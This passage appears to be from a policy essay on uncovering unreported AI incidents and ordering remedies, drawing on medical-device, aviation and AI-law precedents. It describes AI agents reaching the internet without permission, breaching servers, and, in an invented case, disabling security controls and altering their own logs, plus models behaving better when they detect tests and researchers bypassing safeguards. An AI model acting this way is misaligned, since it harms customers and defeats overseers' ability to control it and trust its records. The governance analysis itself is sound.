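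The legal duty to report helped, but not enough. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO could not accurately determine how many were complying.

GAO had a better test in recalls, because a company that recalls a dangerous product knows about the danger. Manufacturers had sent the required notices in only 16 of the 31 high-risk recalls since the duty began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Device Defects Held to Go Unreported* (1989). The FDA had learned of most recalls by inspecting company records or hearing from users and competitors. An industry lawyer replied that the rules were ambiguous and that well-meaning companies interpreted them differently from the FDA.

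A case from the same period shows how this can happen. Aequitron Medical made a home monitor that sounded an alarm if a patient stopped breathing. After a member of the public told GAO about unreported deaths, its auditors found 70 complaints alleging a death in the company's records from 1983 to 1989. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths. GAO's *Underreporting of Serious Problems With a Home Apnea Monitor* (1990) cautions that the company did not have to report every complaint, since some patients may not have been connected to the monitor when they died. But the FDA examined the records and identified ten complaints that the company should have reported, four of them involving deaths. Aequitron then filed six of the ten, along with 144 reports of alarm failures.

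The company had been reporting only malfunctions it could confirm, a policy GAO considered improper. Most of the monitors that families returned after a death passed the company's tests. But a monitor could miss a pause in breathing because of the limits of its design, and a later test would find no broken part. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reported only behaviour it could reproduce.

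The FDA formally inspected Aequitron eight times between 1984 and 1989, according to GAO's *Medical Device Problem Reporting* (1990). No inspection identified the missing reports until almost four years after the reporting duty began. GAO found no evidence that inspectors had systematically looked for trends in complaints about alarms, or compared the monitor's failure rate with those of competing monitors.

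Collecting more reports did not solve this. Manufacturers sent almost four times as many in 1991–94 as in the previous four years, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the FDA was not systematically ensuring that reported problems received prompt attention. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that FDA analysts read fewer than a third of reports within 30 days of receiving them. They rarely acted when a manufacturer reported late, and when they did, they usually just telephoned. Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient* notes that the inspector general did not estimate how many reports were missing.

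### Protected whistleblowers

The people most likely to know about an unreported AI incident work for the developer. They can tell an authority what happened, who knew and when. Because they risk their jobs by speaking, their willingness to do so depends partly on legal protection.

California's legislators narrowed that protection shortly before they passed SB 53. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments in early September 2025 limited the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The newspaper compared this with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

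Legislators also limited what a whistleblower can report. SB 53 seems to offer some protection before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press concludes that it offers none. By the Public Press's own account, the law protects warnings of a future catastrophe and reports that the developer has broken the law. Failing to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, so a safety employee who reveals that failure should be protected.

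The larger problem is that SB 53 protects only some of the people who might report an incident. The OpenAI team that noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026 might have included infrastructure engineers whose jobs had nothing to do with critical safety incidents. Contractors who review a model's conversations have no protection under the law at all, although the newspaper notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. And because California did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable, even a safety employee could not have said that OpenAI was breaking the law by failing to report it.

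Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people were protected, more of them might abuse the protection, and developers could lose trade secrets or suffer bad publicity. That concern is reasonable for leaks to the press, but it is a weak reason to deny protection to a contractor who reports confidentially to a government office with a duty to keep secrets. California could protect a wider group of people for confidential reports to that office alone.

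New York relies on an existing state law. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so they need not show that anyone has been hurt.

Employees may also stay silent to avoid losing money. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their shares in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it. SB 53 protects salary and benefits, but the San Francisco Public Press found nothing in it about taking back shares. A long-serving employee's shares in a successful laboratory may be worth far more than their salary.

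### Independent audits

An auditor can look for missing reports without waiting for anyone to come forward. Legislators removed the provisions on outside auditing from SB 53 before it passed. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

The Aequitron inspections suggest that an auditor should start from raw material, such as customer complaints, security alerts and logs of what agents did, and ask why each serious-looking item did not lead to a report. An auditor who starts from the developer's list of reportable incidents will mostly find that the developer reported them.

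Random sampling works poorly for this because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. If four incidents had each appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor has to search the whole collection for particular signs, such as connections to outside servers, and then read the results closely. Even then, the search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did.

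The developer usually pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The authority could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

### Victims, researchers and public portals

Outsiders exposed the best-known incidents of 2026. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached its systems, OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. Independent researchers found the posts on the German wiki. As The Next Web points out, an authority that relies on developers' reports will not learn of incidents that developers miss.

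Victims have no reason to protect the developer, and they may see effects that its monitoring misses. But they often cannot tell which company's model was responsible, or whether AI was involved at all. They also cannot see incidents that stay inside the developer's own systems.

Many people who see a problem also never report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% had encountered an adverse event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys differed widely, so these averages are rough. If trained professionals report this rarely, a portal that the public must find on their own will probably receive few useful reports. European law requires governments to encourage health workers and patients to report, for example with information campaigns.

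European medical device law also makes better use of reports from patients and doctors. When one of them reports a suspected serious incident, the authority must make sure the manufacturer hears about it without delay. The manufacturer then has to file its own report or explain in writing why the event does not qualify. If the authority disagrees with the explanation, it can demand the report. The manufacturer can no longer say that it didn't know about the incident, and if it refuses to report, an investigator can check its written explanation.

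California has the portal, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Under the European procedure, the host of the German wiki could have filed a complaint in June, when moderators were deleting the agents' pages. Any developer the agency suspected would have had to answer it. The agency might have had to ask several developers, because the host did not know whose agents they were.

Everhart would prefer a system that does not depend on reports. He and his colleagues suggest adding each device's identification code to health records and insurance claims, so that researchers could look for devices whose patients fare badly. An equivalent for AI would be a code that agents send to the websites they visit. That would help detect ordinary errors, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control might not send the code.

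### Comparing lists of incidents

GAO found missing device reports by comparing a list of recalls with a list of notices. An AI authority could similarly compare the reports it has received with public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news coverage. It should then ask the developer about any serious incident that appears only in a public collection.

Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose developers have reported 20 incidents, and an independent database lists 15 that meet the same legal definition. Ten appear on both lists, so the reports cover two-thirds of the database. If they also cover two-thirds of all incidents, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, so about five are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

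The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. This is doubtful for AI, because a famous incident is likely to reach both the newspapers and the authority, while a little-known one inside a laboratory may reach neither. The estimate would then be too low. With so few incidents, moving a single one from one list to the other would also change the estimate a great deal.

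News databases are better suited to recruitment software and chatbots, which affect many people, than to frontier models in internal use. Officials would also need to sort the entries, since most incidents in the news fall below the legal thresholds. Even MAUDE, the official database for medical devices, may be a poor guide to AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well it captures the problems typical of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

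### Penalties for false or incomplete statements

The authority needs some assurance that the answers it receives are true. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web notes, as well as for breaking the Act's main rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine for incomplete information matters because a company can mislead an investigator without lying, as the robotaxi company Cruise did by leaving the worst part of a crash out of its account.

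A penalty for false statements works best when the form asks precise questions. Manufacturers left out the date or gave an invalid one in almost one in six of the reports that Everhart and colleagues studied. An official can seldom prove that a blank was dishonest. If the form asks when any employee first saw the problem, an official can much more easily use emails to prove that an answer is false.

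Fear of such a penalty could also make first reports vague. Anthropic's early explanation of its models' break-ins was partly wrong, and the company later corrected it. If an authority punished that kind of mistake, developers would write as little as possible in the first few days. The penalty should therefore apply only to statements that a developer knew were false or had no reasonable basis for, and to errors it found but did not correct.

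### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

Outside monitoring can also uncover violations that have harmed nobody. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegations.

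OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, says that the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI has promised to assign the model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk, and the tier determines the safeguards the model needs. The Midas Project checked the documents that OpenAI published for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found that none of them gave a tier for any of the four risks.

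OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under another policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

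OpenAI's answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because it published a rating for Astra under the other policy. It is much less convincing for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework has no such assessment. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and the dispute would then be about whether it had promised to publish them. Outsiders can't find out, but California's attorney general could ask for the assessments and their dates. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

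The Midas Project could make this complaint without an inside source because both the promise and the model documents were public, and anyone can repeat the comparison. The same method would not have uncovered the events on OpenAI's internal systems in May and July, because the company had published nothing about them.

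## Ordering a remedy

Even if California's attorney general agreed with the Midas Project about OpenAI, he could not use SB 53 to make the company reassess a model or take it off the market. The law allows penalties but gives no official the power to order a remedy. That is a serious gap when a dangerous model is still running, because a penalty for last month's incident may not prevent the next one. The European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the FRONTIER bill would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend one.

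### Kinds of order, from mildest to most severe

The tests and periods in this table are typical of product safety and consumer law, though statutes vary.

| Order | Usual legal test | Duration | Hearing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan with dates | A breach or a known defect | Weeks or months | The company comments first | The authority accepts proof that the work is done |
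| Notice to users | A risk that users could reduce if they knew about it | Days or weeks | Short consultation | The company shows that it has reached users |
| Restriction on certain users, features or permissions | A serious risk from a particular use | Until a safeguard is in place | Before the order, except in an emergency | Tests show that the safeguard works |
| Suspension | A serious and urgent risk | Days to months, sometimes renewable | Often after the order | The order expires, the company fixes the fault, or a court intervenes |
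| Withdrawal or recall | A serious risk that the company cannot correct in time | Usually permanent for that version | Before the order, or soon after it | The company has removed or repaired the copies it can reach |
| Independent monitor | Doubt about the company's own account of its conduct | One to several years | The company negotiates terms or argues in court | The monitor's term ends |
| Deletion of a model | Unlawful data or conduct behind the model | Permanent | The company agrees, or argues in court | The company proves that it has destroyed the model |

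A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also retrieves or disables copies that customers already have. An authority can add a monitor to any of the other orders. Companies often resist monitors more than repairs, because a monitor is an outsider who reads their internal documents for years.

### What European authorities can order

Article 79 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that present a risk. If a national authority finds that such a system also breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days to do so, according to the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system, according to the summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*.

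Fifteen working days is enough time to add a warning or switch off a feature, but often not enough to retrain a model and test the result. A provider whose system has a serious fault will therefore usually have to withdraw it before repairing it.

A system can also be dangerous without breaking any rule. For example, triage software might meet every requirement but regularly miss one rare condition. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82*, the authority can still require the company to remove the risk. Authorities will have few breaches of the rules for high-risk systems to act on until those rules take effect in December 2027. After that, a serious incident report could quickly lead to a recall or sales ban, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) warns.

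For general-purpose models, the Commission's powers are in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. It may request that a provider:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a "request", even though the word suggests that compliance is optional. The most severe measures have the loosest explicit test, since a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents, so the Commission cannot use that item to request a missing report, though it can fine the provider for failing to submit one.

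The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take the matter no further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it reopen a closed case if the provider breaks those commitments or the measures fail.

That regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one that looks sound before a full investigation) that the provider has broken the Act. The provision sets no end date for the measures. As worded, it applies only before the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, so it may need to decide on any interim measures against OpenAI and Anthropic before opening such proceedings against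 them.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital stating that providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but an authority can skip this step in an emergency.

The main weakness of the European powers is that they concern products on the market. An order to withdraw OpenAI's research prototype after the Hugging Face breach would have achieved nothing, because the prototype had not been released. The Commission might treat stopping internal use as a "mitigation measure", but the provider would have a good argument that the Act does not cover internal use.

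### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER bill

Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit the order to certain users, purposes or safeguards. Licensed assessors who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

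The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would have orders issued in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. Before it was issued, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the provisional order |
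| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the application |
| Provisional order expires | 45 days after it is served, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier |
| Final order expires | 90 days after it is issued, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |
| Secretary decides on a request to lift the order | 14 days after receiving it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could have a decision by day 31. The provisional order would then expire by day 38 unless the Secretary had issued a final one. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to present the evidence and prove that it was adequate. This is a strong protection, but the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer.

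Courts could review only final orders, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order that expired after 45 days might therefore never come before a judge, even if it was baseless. The bill could allow an expedited appeal after the hearing, which would avoid the delay that immediate review could cause in a real emergency.

Every order would have to list the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the model.

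Section 8 is much less useful for ordinary incidents. An agent that repeatedly broke into small companies' servers would probably not meet the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. For lesser dangers, the bill relies mainly on penalties and on assessors who recommend corrections to the largest developers. A power to order a corrective plan or restrict one permission would be a useful addition.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow restrictions on risky models as well as shutdowns (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

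### Powers in South Korea, Canada and other US laws

South Korea's science ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the AI Basic Act and order the company to stop or correct it. It can issue the order only if the company has broken a duty, such as managing the risks of a high-impact system. The ministry has no equivalent of Article 82 of the EU AI Act, which covers systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous.

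Canada's AIDA would have given the minister a wider choice of orders. The minister could have ordered an audit, required the company to act on the findings, or made it publish information about the system. The minister could also have ordered the company to stop using a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". That test would have covered a danger to a few people, which Section 8 of FRONTIER would not cover.

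The US Senate's AIRIA bill was narrower. It would have let the Commerce Department ban a company from deploying a critical-impact system for intentional violations of the law, but not for unintentional ones, however dangerous.

The Federal Trade Commission has gone furthest, using consumer protection law to make companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. It had 90 days to do so and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

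These two settlements were about how the companies had obtained their data, so they are weak precedents for ordering a developer to delete a model only because it is unsafe. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a closer precedent, because the chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete the models.

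California could ask a court for an injunction under its general law on unfair business practices. Getting an injunction is slower than issuing an administrative order, and the state would first have to connect the danger to an unlawful or unfair practice. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws also rely on disclosure and penalties rather than product recalls.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

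The US government has already forced the suspension of two frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

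Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said the order did not specify the government's concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A senior government official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the reported weakness (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

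Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including competitors' models, and found that they could all identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the code. If those results are right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

The company trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

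The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours and restore access in stages. But the order was poorly suited to the problem. It restricted access by nationality, although users of any nationality could exploit the filter's weakness, and it resulted in a worldwide shutdown. The government also never published a finding or the conditions for lifting the order, so other developers learned little about what would trigger another.

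Section 8 of FRONTIER would have required the order to describe the danger, any available repair and the conditions for lifting the order. The government might well have failed the bill's test, which counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But the suspension would have fit within a single provisional order, so Anthropic might never have been heard in court. The bill would also make Section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still argue that export controls served a different purpose, such as denying technology to foreign governments.

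### The Philips breathing machines

The recall of Philips breathing machines shows how slowly remedies can work when a product is in millions of homes. Foam inside the machines could break down, and patients could inhale particles or chemicals from it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Philips starts a voluntary recall |
| March 2022 | The FDA orders Philips to notify patients and others within 45 days |
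| May 2022 | The FDA proposes an order to repair, replace or refund machines |
| April 2024 | A federal court approves a consent decree |

Nine months after Philips began recalling the machines, the FDA concluded that many patients still had not heard about the recall. To order notification, the FDA had to find that the machines presented an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and that notification was necessary. It could have used this power much earlier, since Philips had acknowledged the danger by recalling the machines.

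The proposed repair-or-refund order required more proof. The FDA had to show that notice alone would not remove the risk, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe Philips had not designed or made the machines properly by the standards of the time. It also had to offer Philips a hearing. The FDA never finalised this order, and the consent decree came almost two years after the FDA proposed it.

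The decree stopped Philips from making and selling most new sleep machines in the US until it met agreed conditions. The company had to hire independent experts and carry out an FDA-approved recall plan. It could still service existing machines and supply parts. This was sensible because patients who suddenly lost treatment could also have been harmed. A hospital that depends on an AI system would need similar protection.

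Counting repaired machines would have overstated how many patients were safe, because the repairs caused problems too. In late 2021 the FDA said that the replacement foam in a similar device sold abroad had failed a chemical safety test, and it asked for independent testing. A year later Philips reported that new foam in some repaired ventilators could come loose and block the airflow.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

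The FAA kept more control over the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and after China, the EU and others had grounded it. The day before, the agency had said it saw no basis for a grounding, but it changed its position when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities with the Lion Air crash.

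US law allows the FAA to issue such an order without a prior hearing if an emergency requires immediate action. A company can then challenge it in a federal appeals court. The order had no expiry date, and the FAA refused to commit to a timetable even though Boeing repeatedly predicted a quick return to service.

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, subject to these main conditions:

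- New software had to compare both sensors, activate MCAS only once for each high reading, and leave pilots able to override it.
- The alert for disagreement between the sensors had to work on every aircraft.
- Airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service.
- Pilots had to learn revised procedures and train in a simulator.

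The FAA also took back the job of approving each new MAX for flight, which it had delegated to Boeing. Outside testing helped in June 2019, when FAA pilots in a simulator found another flight-computer problem that Boeing then had to fix. European regulators ran their own review and didn't let the aircraft fly again until January 2021.

If the grounding had followed FRONTIER's timetable, with a full 45-day provisional order, the FAA would have needed a final order and six renewals. The agency would have had to justify the grounding regularly, but each renewal would also have given Boeing a chance to press for an early return. An AI authority could reduce that pressure by publishing the technical conditions in the first final order.

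The conditions covered little beyond the known fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a defect that no test of MCAS could have found. When an investigation finds weaknesses in a company's management as well as its product, the company may need a monitor after the product returns to service.

### What is different about AI

A developer can change a hosted model much faster than Philips could replace the foam in its recalled breathing machines. It can return customers to an earlier version (rollback) or remove one of the model's permissions, such as internet access. Rollback works best when the developer keeps the earlier version ready to run. It doesn't help if the older model has the same fault, and it may break software that customers built for the new version.

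An access limit enforced by separate software is often a better first measure than retraining, because it works even if the model's behaviour does not change. Retraining takes longer and may create new problems. It can also teach a model to avoid a behaviour only in situations that resemble the training examples.

An authority can also order a halt to internal use, but outsiders cannot easily see whether the developer has obeyed. To check, the authority would need logs of access to the model, kept on systems that the model cannot alter. The order should still let engineers run the model in isolation to test repairs. The FAA similarly allowed special flights without passengers while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded.

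No order can recall open weights, the model files that anyone can download and run. The developer can remove its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but copies on private computers will keep working. FRONTIER's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates, and others who knowingly act with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the model would be free to use it. An authority can do far more about an open model before its release than after. After release, warning likely victims may be the most useful remedy left.

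Showing that a fix works is hardest when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

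Those tests must also resemble real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would for a customer, and an attacker will look for methods that nobody tested. Anthropic's figure of 99% applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. The European Commission can demand the same access that a provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators' work. The provider then has less opportunity to tune the model to the evaluators' tests.

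### A model order for an invented case

In March 2028, a developer reports that version 4.2 of its server-management agent has switched off security controls at three customers and then altered its own logs. One customer, a hospital, lost its pharmacy system for six hours. Version 4.2 has completed about 60,000 tasks with administrator permissions, so the known failure rate is one in 20,000. Nobody has seen version 4.1 do this. The developer's engineers also use version 4.2. The authority can legally restrict any model that presents a serious risk to others.

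| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Version 4.2 disabled security controls at three customers between 2 and 9 March and altered its logs. The customers' network records confirm this. The cause is unknown. |
| Measure | The developer must remove version 4.2's administrator permissions, both for customers and for its own staff. It may offer version 4.1 instead, and may test version 4.2 in isolation. It must preserve the model, logs and training records. |
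| Deadline | 24 hours to remove the permissions, 48 hours to tell customers, and 10 days to submit a corrective plan. The order expires after 45 days unless the authority makes a new finding. |
| Proof of completion | Permission records from systems the agent cannot alter, the number of customers who have confirmed the notice, and a signed statement from a named executive. |
| Independent check | The authority chooses an evaluator, and the developer pays. The evaluator has the same access as staff and designs tests the developer has not seen. |
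| Conditions for lifting | 300,000 realistic administrator tasks without a recurrence, then 30 days with a small group of customers. If the cause is still unknown, separate software must also block changes to security controls until a person approves them. |
| Hearing | The developer may request one within 10 days, and the authority must decide within 10 more. Either side may then go to court. |

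The order removes only the permissions that made the failures dangerous, so customers can keep using version 4.2 to write reports or answer questions. A full shutdown would be justified if the agent had also found ways to regain its permissions.

Version 4.1 may be unsafe even though nobody has detected an incident involving it, since it could have altered its logs too. Before the authority treats it as safe, the evaluator should search customers' network records for similar events. If the search finds one, the authority can extend the order to cover both versions.

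Requiring 60,000 tests without a failure would be too weak, because that result would show only that the failure rate was probably no higher than before. A run of 300,000 would show at least a fivefold improvement. The requirement for human approval matters because the developer may never find the cause. With that requirement, the agent could return to work before the failure is fully explained, since a person would still have to approve any change that could leave a hospital unprotected.

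## Moving from correction to penalties

The order in this example would make the agent safer, but the authority would still have to decide whether to fine the developer. The developer reported the incident itself, which counts in its favour. If the authority fined it heavily anyway, other developers would learn not to report incidents. But if the authority never fined anyone, developers would have less reason to spend money on safety. Two theories offer ways to balance these risks. Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and moves to penalties when persuasion fails, while deterrence theory sets the penalty according to the chance of catching a violation.

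### Persuasion first

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends a strategy called tit for tat. The regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. In the book's "enforcement pyramid", the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

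The strategy assumes that companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. Some managers cared mainly about money, but others quite often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Starting with punishment can insult managers who would have cooperated and make them resist. Persuasion alone fails with companies that care only about profit. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

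Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw coal mine safety managers take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. A safety engineer at an AI company might do the same, but probably not for an official who has come to bring charges.

The middle steps of the pyramid matter because a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want a sanction for every level of seriousness, including a severe one that the regulator rarely needs. California's frontier law has the opposite problem, with nothing above a modest civil penalty.

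Escalation also discourages stalling. If a regulator is always willing to keep negotiating, a company can save money by prolonging the talks, since each month postpones the cost of the repair. The company gains much less from stalling if the regulator has announced the date of the next step.

### Where gradual escalation fails

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) collects the main objections to the enforcement pyramid. One is that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may have to start near the top. If a model were helping someone make a biological weapon, a letter asking the developer to fix the problem would be too weak a response.

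This objection is right about orders but weaker against using the pyramid to guide fines. Ayres and Braithwaite's example places a temporary shutdown above prosecution, as though stopping a product were always the harsher punishment. An authority can instead decide separately whether the product is dangerous enough to need an immediate order and whether the company's conduct warrants a fine. It could suspend a developer's model within hours but give the developer only a warning for an honest mistake.

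Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will sometimes fail. A company that expects to deal with the regulator only once has no reason to build trust. A few owners resent regulation so much that they would rather close than comply. Neither case seems common among frontier developers, which expect to release models for years.

Another objection is that basing penalties on cooperation can be unfair. A cooperative company that has hurt thousands of people may receive a smaller fine than an uncooperative one that committed a minor breach. Published guidelines can reduce this problem. For example, the seriousness of the breach could set a range of fines, and the company's conduct could determine where in the range the fine falls.

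Regulators often fail to escalate. Baldwin and Black list several reasons, including a lack of evidence, money, legal powers or political support. Mascini (2013) also observes, in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out. For example, the FDA analysts who responded to late device reports with a telephone call had escalating sanctions available on paper but did not go beyond the first step.

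Regulators may also respond differently to the same AI incident. New York's regulator might send the developer a friendly letter while Illinois's prepares a lawsuit. The developer's lawyers would then advise it to say as little as possible to both.

The most serious long-term danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Persuasion depends on close and repeated contact, which also makes capture easier. An AI authority would be especially vulnerable because it would deal constantly with the same few companies and need their engineers to explain the technology.

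As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing public interest groups into the process with legal powers of their own. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Critics reply that such groups could become unofficial regulators and that people will dispute whom they represent. Confidentiality is a further obstacle in AI, since a watchdog that cannot read incident reports cannot tell whether the authority is too lenient. The authority could at least publish how many late reports it received each year and how it dealt with them.

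The best overall evidence moderately supports mixing persuasion and punishment. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. Punishment alone and new laws alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulation, such as regular inspections combined with education, had some effect, but the results varied between types of study. Only combinations of several measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. However, 3ie, a nonprofit that grades research reviews, has low confidence in this review. The studies also covered many kinds of offence, so they provide little evidence on the right order of steps for a late incident report.

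### The price of silence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a government can deter offenses at lower cost by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. A company with a 20% chance of being fined $10 million faces the same expected penalty as one that is certain to be fined $2 million.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) adds companies and people who report their own violations to a model of law enforcement. In the basic model, an offender who reports pays a fixed sanction *r*. One who stays silent has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a larger sanction *s*. The offender reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If *s* is $10 million and *p* is 20%, the offender reports as long as *r* is no more than $2 million.

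If *r* equals *ps*, anyone considering a violation expects to pay $2 million whether or not they report it, so the discount for reporting does not make violations more attractive. The government saves money because it does not have to investigate those who come forward. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell also mention that an early report can help limit the harm, an advantage that matters greatly for AI.

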